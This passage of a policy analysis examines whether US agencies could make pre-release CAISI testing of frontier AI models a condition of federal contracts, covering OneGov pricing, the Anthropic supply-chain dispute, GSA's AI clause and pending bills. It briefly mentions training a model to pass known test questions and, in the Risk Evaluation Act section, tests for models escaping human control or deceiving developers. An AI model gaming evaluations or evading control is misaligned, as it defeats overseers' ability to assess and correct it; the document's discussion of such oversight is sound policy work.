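Tillipman has some evidence that testing and buying are becoming more closely linked. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA to help with evaluations for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI models. In June a national security memorandum required defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies. An official might count a refusal to share a model as such conduct. But Tillipman does not report that any official has done so, or that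 a model needs a CAISI test to get onto USAi.

Tillipman cites no solicitation, award or refusal that depended on taking part in the order's scheme. Neither does the Center for American Progress, which calls the scheme voluntary "in name only" and so had good reason to mention one. No example appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Tillipman was writing before the framework existed and federal purchases often take many months. Classified purchases are also not public, and a small advantage in an agency's ratings could easily go unnoticed.

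A testing condition would be easier to find if agencies imposed it openly. After an earlier Trump order against "woke AI", for example, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers a letter that made compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid. Tillipman describes no such letter for frontier model testing.

The best-known federal AI deals also came before the order. In May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Joining the order's framework therefore cannot have been a term of those deals when the department announced them.

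Tillipman uses Anthropic's contract dispute with the government to show what happens to a company that defies it. But Anthropic had been letting CAISI test its models since 2024, well before the government labelled it a supply chain risk, so the dispute didn't arise from a refusal to be tested. Nor did cooperating with CAISI protect the company. Other suppliers probably did learn to be careful when dealing with the government, but that lesson isn't specific to testing.

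Companies seem to connect safety measures with sales. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology giants were pitching ideas so that they could keep getting federal contracts. A supplier can feel pressure before any agency sets a condition. This makes Tillipman's prediction plausible, but she describes a likely future more than an existing rule.

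### Licensing or a buyer's choice

Critics on the left and right say the administration has already created de facto licensing, in which a developer needs official permission in practice though no law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this view of the order. The Center for American Progress is most worried about favouritism. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election, though it does not claim that either has happened.

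Just Security, a law and policy site, published a more reassuring legal argument that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop it from trying. The argument is less reassuring about an informal permit. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no permit decision to challenge, and the order expressly gives companies no right they can enforce in court.

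Supporters of a contract condition can reply instead that a buyer may choose what it buys, whereas a licence determines whether a company can sell to anyone. If the pensions bureau buys only tested models, Ellery can still sell an untested one to every bank in the country. Khan views OpenAI's purchasing limit favourably for much the same reason.

Tillipman doubts that the government is an ordinary buyer, because it also writes the rules and controls who may compete for its business. Its requirements can reach companies that never sign a federal contract, such as the developer whose model Northgate resells. They can also affect private customers. Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use, and many suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate federal line. A developer might likewise put every model through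 government testing to avoid maintaining separate versions for agencies and other customers.

A classified standard weakens the buyer's argument further. Ellery could protest the bureau's published terms if they were unfair, but it might never get a court to review the classified threshold behind them.

The strength of the argument depends on what the government demands in return for a contract. The bureau has a good reason to want a test of the model that will read its pension files. It has much less reason to refuse that model because the developer would not delay the public release of a different model. OpenAI's purchasing limit is the first kind of demand, for a test of the model the government would use. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation ties federal contracts to a "greenlight for release", which is much closer to a licence for any developer that cannot afford to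 lose the government's business.

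## Which contracts and developers would the condition reach?

Almost every leading American developer now sells models to federal agencies and would therefore be subject to the condition. Most earn only a small share of their revenue from those sales. A developer that refused testing would often risk more through its other ties to the government, such as security clearances and sales to defence contractors, than through the lost contracts.

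### The OneGov deals

Under OneGov, GSA agrees a price with a technology company and lets every agency buy at that price. On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, through the programme for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Six days later, GSA added two versions of Anthropic's Claude, also for $1, and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. On August 21, it announced Google's Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency through 2026. Later deals with xAI and with Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, cost even less.

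Three other companies made different kinds of deals. GSA estimated that an agreement with Amazon Web Services would save agencies up to $1 billion on cloud computing, modernisation and training. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies that already had its top-tier office licence. Meta's deal covered its Llama models, which were already free for anyone to download.

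The low prices let agencies try the products before committing to a long-term purchase. A GSA official told FedScoop that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access.

When their first terms ran out, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI start-ups, began charging for use. Since October 1, 2026, OpenAI has charged agencies half price for tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers bill. The agreement lasts 27 months and has no minimum order, according to GSA. The offer also includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and waives a $15 monthly platform fee, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. Anthropic kept its old price for an extra month, according to Robles (2026) in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*. It then agreed to a 40% discount, also with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson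 (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. State and local governments can use both new deals. Google has kept its 47-cent price. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that the agency updated on November 25, gives the current terms.

| Company | First OneGov deal | Terms in late November 2026 | Announced CAISI agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Yes |
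| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini for Government, $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok, $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Copilot, free for up to a year for some agencies | Not on GSA's list of AI prices | Yes |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro, $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | No |
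| Amazon | Cloud services and training | Not on GSA's list of AI prices | No |
| Meta | Llama, free | Not on GSA's list of AI prices | No |

GSA would find it easiest to add a testing condition when a contract comes up for renewal. Google's, xAI's and Perplexity's terms end in early 2027, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's run for about two more years. But agencies have not promised either company a minimum spend, so if one refused testing, they could stop ordering from it without breaking the agreement. GSA also issued a general AI contract clause in autumn 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers and others greeted the clause with both relief and worry.

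### The Defense Department's agreements

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, offered developers much more money. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI had signed one with the same ceiling in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. The department committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI.

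OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements were prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible arrangement that Congress allows for research and prototypes. The FAR does not govern them, so a testing condition in the FAR would miss some of the best-known military AI deals unless the department added the condition to each one.

The department has since brought more suppliers into its most sensitive work. OpenAI announced a new deal with it on February 27, 2026, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The agreements with eight companies for classified networks followed in May.

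The department already tests what it buys. Before it approves a new Claude model for use, its own staff and outside cloud providers run security tests and compare the model's answers with those of people and other models, without supervision from Anthropic. For military buyers, a CAISI test would add to this existing check. It would be new in one respect, because the department tests a model before the military uses it, and those tests do not affect when the public gets it.

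### Developers without a testing agreement

Of the eight companies in the table, only Amazon, Meta and Perplexity have no announced agreement with CAISI. One of them might have an unannounced agreement, since NIST does not have to publish them all. The condition would affect each company differently.

Perplexity's search tool uses models from several other developers alongside its own. Much like Northgate, the reseller in the invented pensions purchase, it could choose to offer agencies only the models that CAISI had tested. Amazon develops its own Nova models but also sells Claude and other companies' models through its cloud service. It could keep most of that business even if it never let CAISI test Nova.

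Meta would be harder to reach. An agency can download Llama without signing a contract with Meta, so a rule about who may win contracts might never apply. OpenAI's proposed limit would apply because it covers the systems agencies use as well as those they buy.

The condition would affect only foreign developers that want federal customers. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would face the same condition as American companies if they bid. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have practically no federal sales to lose, so the condition would give them no reason to show CAISI a model before release.

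The government could still buy a Chinese model through a reseller. Suppose Northgate downloads a DeepSeek model, adapts it and offers it to the pensions bureau. If the developer must have an agreement with CAISI, the bureau has to reject the offer. But if CAISI only needs to have tested the model, the offer might qualify. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so CAISI has tested them without an agreement. To keep the model out, the bureau would then need a separate rule or would have to consider the test results.

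If the condition covered only the models that agencies buy, an American developer could also keep a more capable model for its own staff and never submit it for testing.

### What would a refusal cost?

The developers earned almost nothing from the first OneGov deals. If each of the 120 orders cost $1, agencies paid about $120 in total. Robles describes Anthropic's price as $1 per user, which would make the total larger. But even if agencies had paid $1 for each of the 3.4 million people with access, the developers would have received $3.4 million in total.

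A $200 million defence agreement over two years is worth at most $100 million a year. OpenAI said its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, passed $20 billion in 2025, so the agreement would add at most 0.5%. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, of which $100 million is about 0.7%. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, the figure is about 0.025%. The same agreement mattered more to xAI, which had much lower revenue.

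The new usage deals could be worth much more. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that its discounts will save the government $1 billion. If the discount is 40%, the full price is $2.5 billion and governments will pay $1.5 billion. Over the agreement's roughly 27 months, that is about $670 million a year, or just under 5% of the February revenue rate.

With a defence agreement at its ceiling, the total would be about $770 million a year, equal to 20 days of revenue at the February rate. This probably overstates what a refusal would cost, because the estimate includes state and local customers, which a federal condition would not directly cover, and Anthropic's revenue has grown since February. GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, but this may also be an overstatement, since agencies might never have bought so much at full price.

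A loss of this size would probably make a developer accept an access-only condition. Five developers already give CAISI access for free, so the extra cost to them would be small. A pass-fail condition could cost much more. If a failed test kept a flagship model off the market for several months, a developer might earn more by releasing it and giving up its federal sales.

Excluding a whole company rather than just its models would be a far heavier penalty, but a less believable one. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell agencies office software or cloud computing, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the military and astronauts for NASA. The government would struggle without these suppliers, and is unlikely to stop buying rocket launches because an xAI model had not been tested.

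Some of a developer's other losses would take a long time to reverse. The Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and a company that leaves classified work may eventually lose its clearance. Defense contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. If the condition covered those products, contractors would have to replace the models of any developer that refused testing, and some might then stop using that developer's models in their other work.

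### The dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how far officials can go beyond declining to buy. It began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department wanted a contract term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

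On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with any agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

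Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Agencies began to drop Claude within hours. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Anthropic about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

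In his memorandum, Michael had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the operation, and had offered to help the department switch suppliers.

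On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation under the older law and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that officials had not explained why the department's own tests would fail to catch a harmful change in Claude. But she did not require anyone to buy Claude, and *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (Alder, 2026) reports that she accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

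A month later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. The judges thought Anthropic could limit what the software does, because it shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department will need new versions. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

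Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, also objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On the other side, Thayer had criticised Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

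The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

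Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also told the California court that its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100% if the blocked measures returned. A testing condition would normally cause much smaller losses, because Hegseth had tried to stop contractors from using Claude even in work unrelated to the military.

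Meanwhile, civilian agencies were using Claude more than ever. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February, and about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use Claude. GSA signed its new deal for discounts on Anthropic's products a month after the appeals court upheld the designation, while another part of the government was treating the company as a security risk.

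Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite this pressure. The export controls of June 2026 got quicker results. The administration and the company agreed on safeguards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within weeks, and CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the government then removed the controls. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could fix a weakness in a model without abandoning a principle. A request for testing is closer to the June case, at least for developers that already work with CAISI.

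Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer that refused testing could lose much more than one contract. If the Defense Department made CAISI testing an essential contract term, it might try to treat a company that refused as a supply chain risk. That would stretch the ruling, since the judges were considering limits on how the military could use Claude, not a refusal to let officials examine it.

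## Can the executive branch impose the condition without a new law?

The executive branch could probably impose the condition without a new law if it covers only the model an agency is buying. A condition covering every model a developer makes would be much harder to defend in court, because the government would be using a contract to control products it has no plan to buy. Either way, the legal authority would have to come from the buyer, since CAISI cannot require testing.

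### What CAISI can do on its own

No statute establishes CAISI. Tillipman thinks Congress should establish it by statute, and several bills would do so. For now the office relies on NIST's general powers to do research, develop measurements and cooperate with companies, and on the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. That act directed NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress sets the office's funding each year.

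These laws allow CAISI to test a model that a developer hands over, but not to demand a model or punish a developer that refuses.

An agency can ask for much more as a buyer than it can order a company to do, because the company is free to turn the contract down. The invented Federal Pensions Bureau cannot order Ellery to share its model with anyone, but it may be able to refuse to buy the model until CAISI has tested it. Agencies made NIST's cybersecurity standards binding through their contracts in much the same way.

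The bureau would still need CAISI to agree to do the testing. Agencies often make such agreements with each other, and CAISI already has one with GSA. The harder legal question is whether the bureau may set the term at all.

### Three routes

Tillipman describes three ways testing could become a requirement for selling to the government. The first is a purchasing statute, which she models on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, the rule on accessible technology. Suppliers had to document that their products met that rule, and other public bodies and businesses then began asking for the same documents. A similar law on testing would settle most of the legal doubts about the condition, but Tillipman thinks Congress may never pass one for the models covered by Trump's June order.

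The second route starts with an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, turns the order into instructions. Agencies then write contract clauses to carry out those instructions, either by amending the FAR and their own supplements or by using a "deviation", an approved departure from the normal rules that can take effect sooner.

Trump used this route in March 2026, when he ordered agencies not to do business with contractors whose diversity programmes he considered racially discriminatory. The council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) wrote model text, and GSA adopted it by deviation. Tillipman notes that such requirements can grow over many years. FedRAMP began as guidance, and the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules for suppliers go back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive information.

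Under the third route, an agency can write the condition into a single solicitation without a general rule, as the pensions bureau might. A contracting officer can also consider testing when deciding whether a bidder is responsible, if the testing is relevant to the bidder's security or ability to do the job.

Under any of the routes, a reseller such as Northgate would have a strong reason to get a written promise from the model's developer. If Northgate certifies that the model meets the bureau's terms and it doesn't, Northgate could be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money dishonestly.

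### What agencies already put in contracts

The Energy Department's "unbiased AI" letter is an example of the second route. Trump signed the executive order behind it in July 2025, and OMB issued its instructions that December. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The letter followed on May 8, so the order became a contract clause in under ten months.

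The clause in the Department of Energy's letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies to subcontractors at every level. Contractors must test their models for political and other bias and check each year that they still comply. If the department asks, they must also describe any pre-deployment red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A contractor that fails to fix a violation can lose payment or the contract. Separately, the letter requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before the department puts a system into use.

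The letter cites NIST's risk framework but never mentions CAISI. It requires reports about a developer's tests but does not give an outside body access to a model before its release. The department could require such access in the same clause, but the clause does not apply to the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), shows how a president can threaten existing contracts. Its rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

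One of those policies directs national security agencies to ensure rigorous testing of the AI systems they adopt, but it does not require developers to submit models before public release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) describes the termination rule as largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic, which did not concern testing.

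NSPM-11 also never mentions CAISI, and the commerce secretary is not among the officials it addresses. It makes the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, responsible for developing standard testing methods. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum that had made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for developers on voluntary testing. A national security agency that wanted to impose a testing condition under NSPM-11 would therefore be more likely to turn to the NSA than to CAISI.

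### GSA's clause

GSA's new AI clause comes closer to a testing condition. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests of a contractor's AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to provide the tools for this, but the government did not have to reveal its methods. The contractor also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version of a model for 30 days before replacing the old one.

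GSA could perhaps have asked CAISI to run these tests, though the draft does not mention CAISI. But the tests covered the product as agencies used it, with its safeguards in place, and did not entitle the government to a version with reduced safeguards or to an unreleased model.

GSA issued the draft in March as part of a periodic update to its standing contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA did not use the traditional rulemaking process and gave suppliers very little time to comment. After strong criticism, GSA published a new draft in June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which gave suppliers until August 3 to respond.

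The June draft kept the government's right to run tests without warning (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Lawyers disagreed about whether it also kept another intrusive provision from the March draft, which barred an AI system from refusing a request because of its developer's own policies. Pullin and her colleagues say GSA removed this provision, while Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among those that stayed. Such a ban would go further than a testing condition, because it would change how a model behaves.

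More than 75 comments arrived by the deadline. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a group representing small technology companies, objected to the secrecy of the government's bias tests. A supplier might not learn how the government had tested its model until the government was already ending its contract. Suppliers would charge more to cover that risk, and small companies without large legal departments might not bid.

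ACT accepted that a company could train its model to pass a test if it knew the exact questions. It asked GSA to provide a fixed, general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract, and to allow reasonable time to correct a failure. The same compromise would suit a CAISI test, since CAISI's evaluators also have reasons to keep some questions secret.

Other suppliers complained about being responsible for models they did not make. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause. The company argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the clause conflicted with normal commercial practice. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, thought developers of open-weight models,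 which anyone can download and run, could not meet the duties that contractors would have to pass on to them.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA gave way on several points in the final clause, dropping most of the language on unbiased AI and limiting what a contractor may owe if the government ends the contract for a violation. But the government can suspend a model at any time, and GSA kept the right to test for safety and for "other factors determined by the Government". That wording would probably cover tests of a model's cyberattack skills.

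The final clause took effect on October 19 as a deviation. GSA planned to add it to its standing contracts in November and to make a formal rule later, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Neither Wiley nor Will reports any role for CAISI.

GSA now requires contractors to pass its terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If Northgate runs a model on its own servers, the model's developer may never see a pension file, in which case the clause would not apply to the developer. That limit makes sense for a rule about protecting data. A testing condition would have to cover the developer whether or not it handles government data, because nobody else can provide an unreleased model for testing.

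### Does the Procurement Act allow it?

Suppose the president wanted to go further than GSA and order a testing clause into every federal AI contract. He could choose between two versions:

- **The narrow clause:** "CAISI must have tested the model delivered under this contract before the agency uses it."
- **The broad clause:** "The developer must give CAISI access to every frontier model it makes, before release, for as long as this contract lasts."

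Presidents usually base such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying, and it lets the president set policies he considers necessary for that purpose.

For decades, courts read this power broadly. In 1979, in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order by President Jimmy Carter that made larger contractors follow his wage and price guidelines. The judges found that the order had a close enough link to economy and efficiency, because slower wage and price rises would probably reduce what the government paid. They warned, however, that they were not giving presidents a "blank check".

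The court rulings against President Biden's vaccine mandate are the most difficult precedent for a testing clause. In September 2021 he ordered federal contractors to follow guidance that required their workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. His administration argued that healthier workers would mean fewer absences and delays. That link is at least as direct as the one in *Kahn*, but federal appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld orders blocking the mandate for at least some contractors.

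The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act lets a president make the government's buying more efficient, but not contractors' own operations. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits wanted clearer permission from Congress for a decision with such wide effects. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate because it thought Biden was acting as a customer, but it later withdrew that ruling as moot because the mandate had ended.

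Appeals courts later split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits sided with the government, and the Ninth ruled against it. Whether a court upheld a testing clause might therefore depend partly on where a developer sued.

The narrow clause has a good chance of being upheld even under the Sixth Circuit's reading. Having CAISI test a model once makes the government's own buying more efficient, because dozens of agencies do not each have to test it or guess at the risks. A model that works as an agent inside an agency's network could also do expensive damage if an attacker took control of it, so the agency has a direct interest in knowing what the model can do.

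A developer's lawyer would question whether CAISI's tests are relevant to work on pension files. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and testing what a model knows about toxins shows little about how well it summarises a claim. The objection is strongest against tests for weapons knowledge, because the model would pose much the same danger whether or not the bureau bought it. The order would be easier to defend if it explained why each kind of test matters to the agencies buying the model.

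The government could defend the broad clause by arguing that it depends on the developer as well as on one product. The developer will replace the current model within months, perhaps with one it is already testing in-house. Trouble with one model can also interrupt supply, as it did in June when export controls took two of Anthropic's models off public access. An agency therefore has some reason to care about everything its supplier releases.

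This argument is weaker because it would justify inspecting almost anything a contractor does. The courts that stopped the vaccine mandate worried about that kind of claim. The broad clause would cover models that no agency wanted, and since nearly every leading American developer sells to the government, it would work much like a general law on testing. Opponents would add that Congress has considered bills on the subject without passing one. Some judges would probably treat the broad clause as a matter for Congress to decide.

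### Competition and commercial terms

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 could limit even a single agency that imposed the condition on its own, without the president. Under the act, a solicitation may restrict competition only as far as the agency's needs require or another law authorises. Ellery could protest to the Government Accountability Office, which would ask whether the restriction was reasonably necessary. Agencies usually get more leeway on matters of safety or national defence.

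The bureau could defend the narrow clause by pointing to the sensitivity of its files and the access the model would have. The requirement that CAISI itself do the test would be harder to defend. In older disputes over product safety marks, the office let agencies require that goods meet a laboratory's standard, but generally expected agencies to accept equivalent proof. The clause would be easier to defend if it allowed a comparable test by another qualified assessor.

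The broad clause is harder to justify as something the bureau needs, because the bureau has no obvious use for a test of a video model that Ellery sells only to film studios. The bureau could reply that the president's order gave it legal authority for the restriction, but then the dispute would again be about the Procurement Act.

If bidders have to complete a test before the award, a separate federal statute on "qualification requirements" probably applies. Under that statute, the agency must explain in writing why it needs the test, choose the least restrictive requirements that will work, and tell bidders what those requirements are. It must also give bidders a prompt chance to take the test, at their own expense, and an explanation if they fail. An agency can waive most of these duties for up to two years.

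These duties would help newcomers. Ellery would gain something close to a right to a test, which neither Americans for Responsible Innovation nor OpenAI included in its proposal. The government would also struggle to use a classified threshold or an unpublished framework as the standard, because bidders could ask what they had to satisfy. The narrow clause probably falls outside the statute, since it allows testing after the award.

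A 1994 law also limits the clauses in federal contracts for commercial products, which include most chatbots and AI models that businesses also buy. As far as practicable, these contracts should contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match customary commercial practice. Palantir's complaint about GSA's clause is strongest on this point. A presidential order requiring the testing clause would largely resolve this objection, if the order itself were lawful.

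The Defense Department could avoid many of these limits by trying out a testing requirement in its "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which the Competition in Contracting Act does not govern.

### How quickly could a clause take effect?

The pensions bureau could put the narrow clause in its next solicitation without seeking public comment. A rule covering many agencies normally takes longer. If a procurement rule would significantly affect contractors, the government must publish it, accept comments for at least 30 days, and wait at least 60 days from publication before it takes effect. Officials can skip these steps temporarily if the need is urgent and compelling.

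GSA took about seven months to turn its March draft into a clause in force. It issued the final version as a deviation, with formal rulemaking still to come. A contractor could argue that a deviation covering thousands of contracts is really a rule and should go through the full rulemaking process from the start. GSA could reply that it accepted two rounds of comments and changed the text in response.

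The administration would have a weaker reply if it required developers to join the unpublished framework under Trump's June order, because most suppliers could comment on the requirement to join but not on what joining would involve.

### Constitutional limits

The government generally may not make a company give up a constitutional right in return for a contract. The leading modern case on such conditions, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), concerned federal grants. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

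The narrow clause covers the product the government is buying. The broad clause reaches beyond that product, but to challenge it, a developer would also have to show that it burdened one of the developer's constitutional rights. The developer might argue that CAISI's access took its trade secrets without compensation, but that claim would be hard to win if it had agreed to the terms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about data that a pesticide maker had submitted when it knew how the government could use them.

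A free speech claim would depend on whether the developer can publish its model while CAISI is testing it. If the broad clause prevented a developer from publishing an open-weight model until the tests were over, the developer could argue that the government was delaying its speech. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, but it is unclear whether they would treat a model's weights the same way. The claim would be much weaker against an access-only condition that let the developer publish on its chosen date.

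Officials could also make a lawful testing clause unlawful by enforcing it selectively. They could defend a clause that applied to every bidder as an essential contract term, relying on the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic. If they enforced it only against a company that had annoyed them, they would risk another loss like the one before Judge Lin.

The five developers that already give CAISI access have little reason to fight the narrow clause. Ellery or a trade association would be more likely to sue. Even a clause that survived every lawsuit could be withdrawn quickly, because a new president can revoke an executive order and GSA can rescind a deviation. Biden's minimum wage order had survived challenges in two appeals courts when Trump revoked it in March 2025.

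## What would the bills in Congress change?

Congress could require developers to take part in testing even if they don't sell to the government. The strictest current bill would do this, while others would give CAISI a permanent legal basis or make the largest developers hire private auditors. None of these bills is known to make testing a condition of federal contracts, and none had become law by early December 2026.

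### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce. Northgate, the reseller in the invented pensions purchase, might count as a developer if it substantially modified a big enough model. The duties begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, long before there is a product to sell. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

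The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme. Its classified tests would measure how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its developers, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary or terrorist group build weapons. The testers' attempts to get past a model's safeguards would have to be at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. The department would also have outside assessors test the systems where feasible.

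The department would also have to look for "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". CAISI has no such task, and it is unclear how anyone could test for this before release, since a model's effect on jobs depends on how employers use it.

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed to run the programme. This could include a system's code, its training data, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of how the developer built it. NIST has not described any access this extensive under its voluntary agreements.

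A developer that did not comply could not legally release the system, sell it, let outsiders use it or publish it for anyone to download. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test. A developer that had supplied everything requested so far could argue that it was free to release the model, but officials could keep asking for more. OpenAI's blueprint would allow a release if the government missed its deadline.

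Stricter rules could come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

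### A legal duty compared with a contract condition

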